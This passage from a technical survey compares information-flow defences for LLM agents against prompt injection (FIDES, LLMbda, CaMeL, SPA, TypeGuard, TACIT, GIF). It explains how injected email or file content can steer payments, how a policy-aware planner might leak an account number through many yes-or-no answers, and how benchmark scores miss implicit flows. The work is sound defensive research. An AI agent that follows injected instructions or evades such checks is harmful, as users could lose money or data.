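The bound protects large secrets over long periods, but it does little for small ones. A 16-digit card number has about 53 bits, but whether the user's balance covers an invoice is only one bit, which a single late output can reveal. Delays also accumulate. In the simple version, six failures increase the interval from 10 to 640 seconds, so a quick answer may have to wait more than ten minutes.

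An agent that receives no requests has nothing to send, which this version would count as a failure. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method so that predictions can use any public information. For example, a schedule could start when a visible request arrives. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) then built the method into a programming language. Programs that pass its type checks provably leak only a bounded amount through external timing. The language also controls delays from hardware such as instruction caches.

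Askarov, Zhang and Myers report that their mitigators combine well with other information-flow controls, but no published agent system seems to include both. The guarantees for FIDES and LLMbda do not cover timing. The fixes that providers deployed in 2025 protect the model's replies but not the agent's own connections to banks, mail servers and websites.

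## Limiting influence by the number of possible values

Predictive mitigation lets some information escape but limits how much. Some agent designers make a similar compromise by letting untrusted data influence an action if the data can take only a few values. If the supplier's email reaches the planner only as true or false, it can determine whether the agent pays the invoice, but it can't supply an account number or an instruction to forward the user's mailbox.

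### Types as part of a label

Costa and colleagues build this compromise into FIDES by adding a type to each label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

An enumeration (enum) is a fixed list of permitted values. A boolean carries at most 1 bit, a choice from n values carries at most log₂ n bits, and a string has no limit. A full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. The join works on each part separately:

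(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

Constrained decoding keeps the quarantined model's answer in the form the planner specified by blocking any token that would violate that form. The planner gives the answer the type it requested, not the type of the text the model read. For example, if the model reads an email, which is an untrusted string, to answer "Is it overdue?", the answer is an untrusted boolean.

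In the invoice task, when the agent inspects this answer, the conversation becomes untrusted with the type `bool`. A policy that accepts untrusted booleans may still allow `send_money`. The same method can release secrets by letting a public tool receive a single true or false about private data.

This works only if the type describes how much the restricted data can convey, rather than the format of the conversation. The user's request is a string. If its label had the type string, the join with any boolean would also be string, and the exception would never apply. Costa and colleagues give user messages the lowest label in the lattice by default, which avoids the problem.

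The limit covers only what enters the conversation. In the calendar task, the agent first asks whether any email requests a meeting, which gives it one untrusted boolean. It then has the quarantined model extract the event details and passes them to the calendar tool inside a variable. The email's sender has one bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but also chooses the event's time and participants. A policy would have to check those arguments separately.

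### An exception that the evaluation didn't use

Garby and colleagues say that the evaluation of FIDES does not use this exception, and Costa and colleagues' paper confirms it. Costa and colleagues tested a planner without constrained decoding because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The planner specified the type of answer the quarantined model should give, but an injected instruction could have made the model return text instead. Their paper lists 27 tools, each with one of three policies, none of which refers to a type.

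In one of their published traces, the user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is higher than 4. The quarantined model answers true, the planner brings that answer into the conversation, and the agent makes the booking. But the policy listed for hotel bookings requires a trusted call, so policy checks, if switched on, should block this booking. With the exception for untrusted booleans, the policy would allow it.

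The exception matters only for tasks where the next step depends on data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as such. Even there it may not help much, since many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a boolean can't convey those instructions.

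### Endorsing a tag in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues object that the exception, like explicit secrecy, makes runs hard to audit. LLMbda has no special rule for small values, so a program has to endorse them explicitly. In Python-like notation, an invoice agent could do it like this:

```python
reply = quarantine("What kind of email is this?", email)         # untrusted
tag = pick(reply, ["overdue", "disputed", "receipt"], "other")   # untrusted
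tag = endorse(tag)                                               # trusted
if tag == "overdue":
    send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

The function `pick` returns the list entry that matches the reply, or "other" if none does. Without it, the program would endorse whatever text the quarantined model returned. With n possible tags, the email can pass at most log₂ n bits to the rest of the program, which is 2 bits for the four tags here. If a malformed reply can also stop the run, there is a fifth outcome and the limit is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Insulated TIPNI preserves the guarantee for secrets despite the endorsement.

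A reviewer can search this program for `endorse` and find every place where untrusted data becomes trusted, along with the question and the permitted answers. A FIDES policy specifies only that a tool accepts booleans, whatever question produced them, so the answers to "Is the invoice overdue?" and "Does the email contain the word 'yes'?" get the same label. A log could record the questions, but the reviewer would still have to work out which answers each payment depended on and whether anyone had meant to allow them.

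One advantage of FIDES is that its labels record the size of the value, whereas LLMbda's `endorse` can be applied to an entire email as well as to a tag. In the experiments by Garby and colleagues, the model wrote endorsements into its plans before it had seen any untrusted data, so auditing them would require reading each new plan. Two attacks on their agent succeeded, both in a task where the agent had to make a payment described in a text file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The same attack failed when endorsement was switched off.

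Limiting the number of possible values could also have stopped these two attacks, because payment details written by a stranger are not a choice from a short list. An `endorse` that required a list of permitted values would be easy to find and would limit the number of values that could pass through it.

### Small answers add up

A sequence of m independent choices among n values has nᵐ possible results, so it carries m log₂ n bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. Twenty-seven can specify any eight-digit account number.

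FIDES's types don't record this accumulation. Since bool ⊔ bool = bool, a conversation has the same type after receiving twenty booleans as after receiving one. Joining a label with itself always gives the same label, whereas two 1-bit answers can carry 2 bits. A monitor could instead give each answer its own identifier, use sets of identifiers as labels, and join labels by taking their union. It could then add up the bits without counting the same answer twice, and refuse a payment that depended on more than a chosen number of bits.

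Costa and colleagues suggest making planners aware of policies so that they can look for plans that comply. If a policy refuses an account number from an email but accepts booleans, such a planner might get the number one bit at a time through 27 yes-or-no questions, which a planner wouldn't normally do. It would only be trying to complete the task, but the attacker's account number would reach the payment.

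A short list also offers little protection if the attacker writes it. Suppose the agent builds an enumeration from three bank accounts named in the supplier's email and asks which one to pay. The choice carries only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, but all three accounts may belong to the attacker, so the permitted values have to come from trusted data.

### Whether every value is acceptable

The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, as the loop that pays instalments shows. In the original invoice example, one bit determines whether the invoice is paid, whether it is for $40 or $40,000. A free-text summary of the same email may carry thousands of bits and do no harm when saved in the user's notes.

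Let V be the set of admitted values, and let a(t, v) be the trusted actions that the agent takes when the trusted information is t and the admitted value is v. An attacker who controls the email can choose v but can't change anything else, so the possible outcomes are

a(t, v) for each v in V.

If the model's replies are random, each v gives a probability distribution over actions instead of a single outcome. A small domain protects the user when all of these outcomes are acceptable. Branch steering in a fixed plan is harmless under the same condition.

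If the tag determines only whether the agent acknowledges an email in English, French or German, a false tag causes nothing worse than a reply in the wrong language. For the invoice, the condition holds if the user is willing to pay today and merely prefers to wait, but not if the user disputes the bill.

Limiting the number of possible values helps mainly because a person can check a short list. A choice among 1,000 public help pages carries about 10 bits, but it is harmless if the user would be happy to send any of them. Values that are acceptable one at a time may be unacceptable together. For example, a user might agree to pay any one of twenty invoices early, but not all twenty on the same day. With one boolean per invoice, there are over a million combinations, too many to review individually.

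### Quantitative information flow

The figure log₂ n is a worst case, since a value with two possibilities may convey much less than one bit. Quantitative information flow is a branch of security research that measures how much information passes, usually by how far an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. A common measure is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. For integrity, X can be the untrusted input and Y the agent's action.

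The quarantined model answers true 70% of the time for one of the two vague emails and 30% of the time for the other. If both wordings are equally likely, the chance of a payment is 50%, so the uncertainty about whether it happens is 1 bit. Knowing the wording reduces this to 0.88 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.12 bits. But the supplier chooses the wording, and the better choice raises the chance of payment from 30% to 70%. The supplier can therefore have a large effect on what the user pays even when the average flow is small.

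*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes quantitative labels as one possible remedy for label explosion. Each output's labels would record how much information the output carries about each input, instead of simply marking every source in the prompt. The paper treats this as an open research direction and describes authorising exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge.

### Measuring flow through a model

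*GIF* (geometric information flow), which researchers at Columbia University released in June 2026, applies this idea to a call to a language model. A model first converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adds a small amount of Gaussian noise U, with variance τ, to the embedding of one span of the prompt, such as a sentence in the supplier's email, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model then produces a next token Y. The geometric information flow from the span to that token is I(U; Y), which is zero exactly when the noise has no effect on the token.

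Computing this exactly would require averaging the model's output over all possible noise. The method instead treats the model as linear near the original prompt. Let J describe how the model's last internal state changes with the span's embedding, let W be the matrix that turns this state into a score for each token, and let p be the vector of next-token probabilities. These combine into one matrix,

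M = JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ.

For a small change u to the embedding, ½uᵀMu is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old output distributions, a standard measure of how easily they can be told apart. The eigenvalues λᵢ of M show how sensitive the output is in different directions. The reported measure is

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ).

In practice, the software estimates the sum of the eigenvalues, which takes less computation. Multiplying the sum by τ/2 gives an upper limit on this measure.

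The researchers prove that the measure is "locally sound", which means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof, which they checked in Lean, assumes that the model is close to linear near the prompt. It guarantees that the measure doesn't underestimate the flow from very small changes, but it doesn't cover larger ones, such as a reworded email. The log₂ n limit, by contrast, holds for every email the supplier could send.

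A score can be low even when the answer depends strongly on the email, because the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two possible answers, the factor is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.001 when p = 0.999. If the email makes the model almost certain to answer true, slight noise barely changes the answer, and the score may be near zero even though the email determined the answer.

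The same caution applies to a case that *GIF* describes as certifying zero flow. An agent rewrites private notes as a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not his address. The method gives the address a score of zero, while an attention-based method attributes 9% of the influence to it. The theorem supports the zero only for small changes to the address, so a very different address could still have changed the comment.

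### How well the scores find attacks

The researchers tested the method on runs by six open models. They used AgentDojo and MCP Security Bench (MSB) for prompt injection, and AgentDAM, a benchmark of web tasks, for leaks of private data. For each tool call, they ranked the earlier tokens by score and measured the share of the top k that came from the injected instruction or the private data. A useful method should give a higher share in runs where the agent broke the rules than in runs where it didn't. The table shows how often this was true when comparing a random run of each kind, with k = 50. Guessing would score 0.5.

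| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Simple gradient, using only the chosen token's score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention scores, as in RTBAS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

With k = 5, the attention method scored between 0.53 and 0.56, and GIF between 0.64 and 0.84. The simple gradient scored close to GIF at both settings, so most of the success in these tests doesn't depend on the geometry the theorem is about. The comparison also relies on the benchmarks' record of which tokens are malicious or private, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

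A more practical test gave a language model the one to three highest-ranked spans and asked it to allow or deny each tool call. The model did 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole transcript. With one span, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. The reduction was smaller on AgentDAM because its transcripts contain less irrelevant text.

Computing the scores requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers also tested whether a small model could score a larger model's runs. Using a model with 0.6 billion parameters to score the runs of one about 200 times larger changed the F1 score of the final decisions by at most 0.7 points. This could make the method usable with closed models, but the proof applies to the model that computes the scores, not to the one that runs the agent.

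The rankings are also more reliable than the amounts. On 150 output tokens, the most precise estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the exact values but a relative error of 36%. In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains an instruction to hire the candidate at $200,000. *GIF* attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the prompt. This is good evidence that the injected instruction had the most influence, but the 82-bit figure does not measure how many different recommendations an applicant could obtain.

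The scores also don't distinguish harmful influence from influence the user wants. In one AgentDojo run, the method traced 31% of the information in an email's recipient address to an injected instruction. The benchmark counted the attack as a failure because the agent sent the wrong text, but an outsider still helped choose the recipient. In the invoice task, the user wants the email to influence the payment, and a truthful "overdue" can get the same score as a false one. The method leaves this judgement to the language model that reviews the highlighted spans. That model also reads the untrusted text, so an injected instruction may mislead it.

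## What agent systems guarantee and what it costs in completed tasks

Published agent systems use similar mechanisms, but their papers claim different properties. FIDES and LLMbda check labels during the run, and CaMeL checks each tool call against a policy. SPA checks the finished plan, f-secure separates the planner from untrusted results, and TypeGuard and TACIT use a programming language's compiler as a barrier.

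### f-secure

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) divides an agent into a planner and an executor. The planner writes one structured step at a time from trusted data. The executor carries out each step and may process untrusted data, but labels prevent untrusted results from returning to the planner. In the invoice task, an instruction in the supplier's email can't add a transfer to the plan because the planner never reads the email.

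Wu and colleagues prove that their system, f-secure, has a property they call execution-trace non-compromise, which Garby and colleagues describe as a form of noninterference for one fixed architecture. Later papers found two gaps. According to *SPA*, f-secure doesn't check the integrity of every tool call's arguments, so the executor could still put an account number from the email into a payment that the planner had already chosen. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that, despite the proof, the working system lets implicit flows taint plans. Any step-by-step planner faces this risk if it learns whether the last step succeeded. If a step fails only because the email has no date, the planner's next step depends on the email even though the planner never saw its text.

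### SPA

SPA (August 2026) calls its planning model once per request. The model writes a complete plan, which can use six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. Tool arguments can contain only constants and references to data, with no arithmetic or text templates, so a verifier can read every dependency from the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had recommended a similar language, with bounded loops and simple conditionals, because Python's exceptions, dynamic typing and reflection make strong information-flow guarantees difficult.

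Before any tool runs, the verifier checks both branches of each condition under the condition's label. A variable created in a branch disappears when the branch ends, so nobody can write Fenton's two-variable program in this language.

The verifier rejects the invoice plan because the plan makes a payment inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. It does this before the agent opens the email, so the refusal doesn't depend on what the supplier writes, whereas a run-time monitor's refusal can. SPA also has no retry loop within a request, since it never sends a rejected plan back to the planner for revision.

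Errors can still carry information between requests. A missing field or a failed tool call ends the request, and SPA stores results only after a request succeeds. Later planners see descriptions of the stored results but not their contents. If a supplier's email makes Monday's request fail, Tuesday's planner sees a shorter list of descriptions and may produce a different plan, which still counts as trusted.

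SPA's display is a narrower channel. When policy forbids showing a value, SPA prints a redaction marker instead, and a marker inside a branch reveals that the branch ran. *SPA* defines a plan as safe if every step satisfies its policy, but it doesn't list a noninterference theorem among its contributions.

### TypeGuard

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, have developers write the whole agent in Haskell, a language in which a program's type records the effects it may have. Garby and colleagues call the system TypeGuard, while the current version of the paper calls it ELBA. Wherever the agent needs a language model, it calls a function named `agent`, which works as follows:

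1. The model receives a prompt, a list of available functions and the type its answer must have, and writes a Haskell program.
2. The compiler checks the program against that type. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The agent runs the program that passed.

For example, if the required type is a plain integer, the program can't send an email or delete a file. In the main example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted`, which the model's code can obtain only by fetching them from DBLP.

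This type guarantees where an entry came from but doesn't restrict why the agent chose it. A program may put one search result into the prompt of a second `agent` call, and text in that result could cause the model to add a different genuine entry. Every entry would still come from DBLP, so the program would pass the check. This is the same problem as branch steering in a fixed plan.

Zhou and colleagues reuse LIO, a Haskell library that tracks labels while a program runs, for information-flow control, which spares them from repeating old mistakes. *IFC Inside* (2015) reports that early versions of LIO let errors such as division by zero pass through to trusted code, which made denial-of-service attacks possible. LIO later adopted a simpler treatment of errors, according to the same paper.

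Zhou and colleagues prove that if Haskell enforces a property for all well-typed programs, and all generated code must pass the type check before it runs, then the property holds for the whole agent. That includes the retry logic, which CaMeL leaves outside its interpreter. But the theorem doesn't itself establish any information-flow property, so the agent can still leak through errors, nontermination or timing to whatever extent LIO permits.

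### TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Scala compiler in a similar way. In its system, TACIT, a capability is a program value that grants access to a resource such as a file or a network connection. This is the older meaning of the word, unrelated to the tags that CaMeL calls capabilities. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use.

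Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can compute on the contents through a method called `map`, which accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. Adapted to the invoice task, the rule works like this:

```scala
balance.map(b => b < amount)                        // accepted
balance.map(b => if b < amount then
                   portal.requestExtension())       // rejected
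```

The first expression compares the balance with the amount due and keeps the answer wrapped. The compiler rejects the second because its function uses `portal`, which can contact the supplier. FIDES would allow the corresponding call because `request_extension()` has no secret arguments. TACIT blocks the call without using a program-counter label, because code that can read the secret cannot act on it.

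The compiler can't rule out exceptions, which arise from low-level events such as running out of memory, so TACIT converts them into ordinary failure values at runtime. Code can wrap these values in `Classified` too. Even a function without capabilities can run for a long time, or forever, when the balance is low, so an observer may still learn something about the balance from the delay.

Odersky and colleagues treat the model that writes the code as untrusted, and assume it may cooperate fully with an attacker. They state that TACIT doesn't prevent untrusted content from influencing the agent, only from causing actions beyond the agent's capabilities. An agent with the capability to pay the supplier can therefore still pay because the payment was falsely labelled "overdue".

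### The guarantees compared

| System | Property claimed | Proof | Scope | Main channels left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-secure | Untrusted results don't affect planned steps | Yes | One fixed architecture | Untrusted tool arguments; implicit flows in the working system |
| FIDES | Explicit secrecy, with policy checks on calls | Stated without a numbered theorem | One planning loop with a deterministic model | Calls selected by secrets; timing and packet length |
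| CaMeL | CFI, with policy checks on calls | No | Plans in a subset of Python | Skipped branches; retries; branch steering |
| multi-CaMeL | CFI for parent and child agents | Argued, assuming tool output can't enter instructions | Agents that call other agents as tools | Branch steering; CaMeL's skipped branches |
| SPA | Every step satisfies its policy, including inside branches | No theorem listed | One plan, checked before it runs | Failures, including their effect on later requests |
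| TypeGuard | Whatever the host language enforces for well-typed programs | Yes, conditional on the host language | The whole application | Choices among permitted actions; LIO's own gaps |
| TACIT | Secrets stay wrapped and code uses only granted capabilities | No machine-checked theorem for the whole system | Code that the agent submits | Choices among permitted actions; nontermination and delays |
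| LLMbda | TIPNI, and for secrets also with endorsement | Yes, checked in Lean | Final states of every program in the language | Whether a run finishes; effects of live tools; timing and size |

LLMbda has the strongest proof, but SPA handles the invoice plan better because its refusal reveals nothing about the email. A proof that covered SPA's verifier would combine these advantages. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers describe a formal treatment of their system as a "crucial direction" for further work.

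### The banking test

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times without an attack (48 runs) and three times with each of nine injections (432 runs). They repeated this with three models and reran CaMeL on two of those models. The table gives the number of attack-free runs, out of 48, in which the agent completed the task.

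| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, may endorse data | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| LLMbda agent, no endorsement | not reported | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | not run | 34 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | not run | 18 |

With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completes 32 runs without policy checks, and 14 of those fail when the checks are on. The LLMbda agent enforces its labels in every run and still does about as well as CaMeL without checks. But this comparison favours LLMbda, because its agent may endorse untrusted data and implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The LLMbda agent's policies may allow some of the actions that CaMeL refused.

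The sample is also small. Garby and colleagues count the 16 tasks, not the 48 runs, as independent observations. With GPT-5.2, the completion rate is 75% ± 18.9 points for their agent and 37.5% ± 26.6 points for CaMeL with checks, so the ranges overlap. Comparing the agents task by task might show a clearer difference.

Without endorsement, the LLMbda agent completed six fewer runs with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5. Three of the tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and take a trusted action based on its contents, which is impossible without endorsement. Two of these were difficult even with endorsement, so the test probably understates how much endorsement can help.

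Attacks succeeded in two of the LLMbda agent's 1,296 attacked runs with endorsement, both using GPT-5.2 and the same poisoned payment file. No attack succeeded in the 864 runs without endorsement, but those runs didn't include GPT-5.2, and the two models they did use had no successful attacks with endorsement either. Comparing the two sets of runs therefore doesn't measure how much risk endorsement adds.

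### Why attack scores reveal little about implicit flows

With GPT-5.2 and no policy checks on its tool calls, CaMeL resisted 239 of the 240 attacks that Garby and colleagues count. They exclude the many attacked runs that didn't finish. Without those checks, the score reflects CaMeL's fixed plan and the models' own behaviour. Information-flow checks could have stopped only one more of the counted attacks.

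The score is high partly because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack need actions that the user's plan shouldn't contain. CaMeL without checks also resisted the attacks in all 141 runs of the other 47 combinations.

TypeGuard and TACIT generate code after reading untrusted data, so their scores are better evidence of how well enforcement works. Garby and colleagues point out that every attack on these systems has to get past the type checks. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite, and TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across four suites and two models.

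Even these results provide little evidence about implicit flows, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only when the agent achieves the attacker's goal. If a false "overdue" makes the agent pay the right supplier a week early, AgentDojo has no attacker goal to check. The tasks also offer few opportunities for this kind of influence. *SPA* classifies only 9 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as having a condition that decides whether a later action happens.

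When few attacks succeed, scoring errors also affect the measured rate. TACIT's single failure occurred because the agent quoted hotel reviews verbatim, and the quotes matched the text that AgentDojo searches for. In a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, SPA had an attack success rate of 0.2%. Some of the attacks counted as successful were in travel runs where SPA had rejected the plan and never completed the user's task.

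A direct test would keep the user's request fixed, change only the untrusted data, and compare the resulting actions. This could find large effects, such as an agent making a payment in 70% of runs instead of 30%, but it would be a poor way to establish probabilistic noninterference, which forbids even the smallest change. A tester would need about 39,000 runs with each version of the data to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 51% at the 5% significance level.

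### Tasks whose steps depend on data

Costa and colleagues explain much of the cost by distinguishing tasks whose steps an agent can fix in advance from tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. Let D be the set of datastores from which a task might start, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task from datastore d. A task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d), taken over every d in D, is not empty.

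A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with one final answer, completes it for every starting datastore. For an agent that hides results in variables, we have to treat a variable as the same argument whatever it contains. "Forward the supplier's latest email to my accountant" is then data-independent, because the agent fetches the email and passes it on without reading it.

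The invoice task is data-dependent. A correct run includes a payment if the email in the datastore reads "overdue" but not if it reads "no hurry", so no single sequence of actions solves both cases.

If two such datastores differ only in untrusted data, an agent that satisfies noninterference must fail the task on at least one of them, however good its planner is.

Hiding results in variables helps with data-independent tasks. Costa and colleagues report that, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With policies switched off, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3%.

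Enforcing policies can still reduce the number of tasks an agent system completes. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks in the Slack suite without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. They quote Zhou and colleagues' explanation that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

SPA lost a similar share of its completed tasks. With the checks on, its completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0% on the whole benchmark, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the version that spreads tasks over several requests.

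However, most of SPA's loss seems to come from explicit flows. The verifier rejected about 53% of plans, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output as an argument to a tool that required trusted data. For example, the policy blocks a payment to an account number read from a file, even if the agent planned both steps in advance. Since so few AgentDojo tasks contain a condition that controls an action, program-counter labels for branches probably account for only a small part of the loss. They would account for more on workloads with more conditional tasks like the invoice payment.

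### How often a person has to approve an action

An agent can ask the user to approve a refused action instead of giving up. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations exaggerated how much security reduces task completion, because they compared a protected agent that never asks for approval with an unprotected one that may do anything. Many commercial agents already ask before consequential actions, so labels can reduce the number of questions by identifying actions that need no approval.

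Two proposed measures describe how much an agent relies on human approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of policy violations that a person would have to approve across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share completed without any. Both measures assume that no attack is under way and that the person approves every request in a successful run.

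Using these measures, they tested Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tells the planning model about labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and which tool calls it expects to make afterwards. The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Agent | Completed without approval | Approvals needed over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
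| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

The last figure follows from the 2.9-fold reduction that Kolluri and colleagues report relative to the basic agent. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8. Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%), and failed tasks don't count towards the load, but this can't explain much of the difference. The gap is only two or three tasks, and each would have had to need about seven approvals to account for the whole difference.

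When all the steps can be fixed in advance, an agent can need no approvals. In WASP, the benchmark of prompt injection on websites, the user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. The basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task.

For data-dependent tasks, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each action. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten to-do items that each require a consequential call, and endorsing the email once replaces ten approvals. But the planner then reads the whole email as trusted text, so an injected instruction that the user overlooks could affect all ten actions.

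A narrower question may not help the user decide. If the agent asks the user to endorse only the answer "true" in the invoice task, the user can't tell from that answer whether the supplier is lying. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these questions to future work but suggest showing the data's labels and origin. For the invoice, the user would also need to see the due date in their own records.
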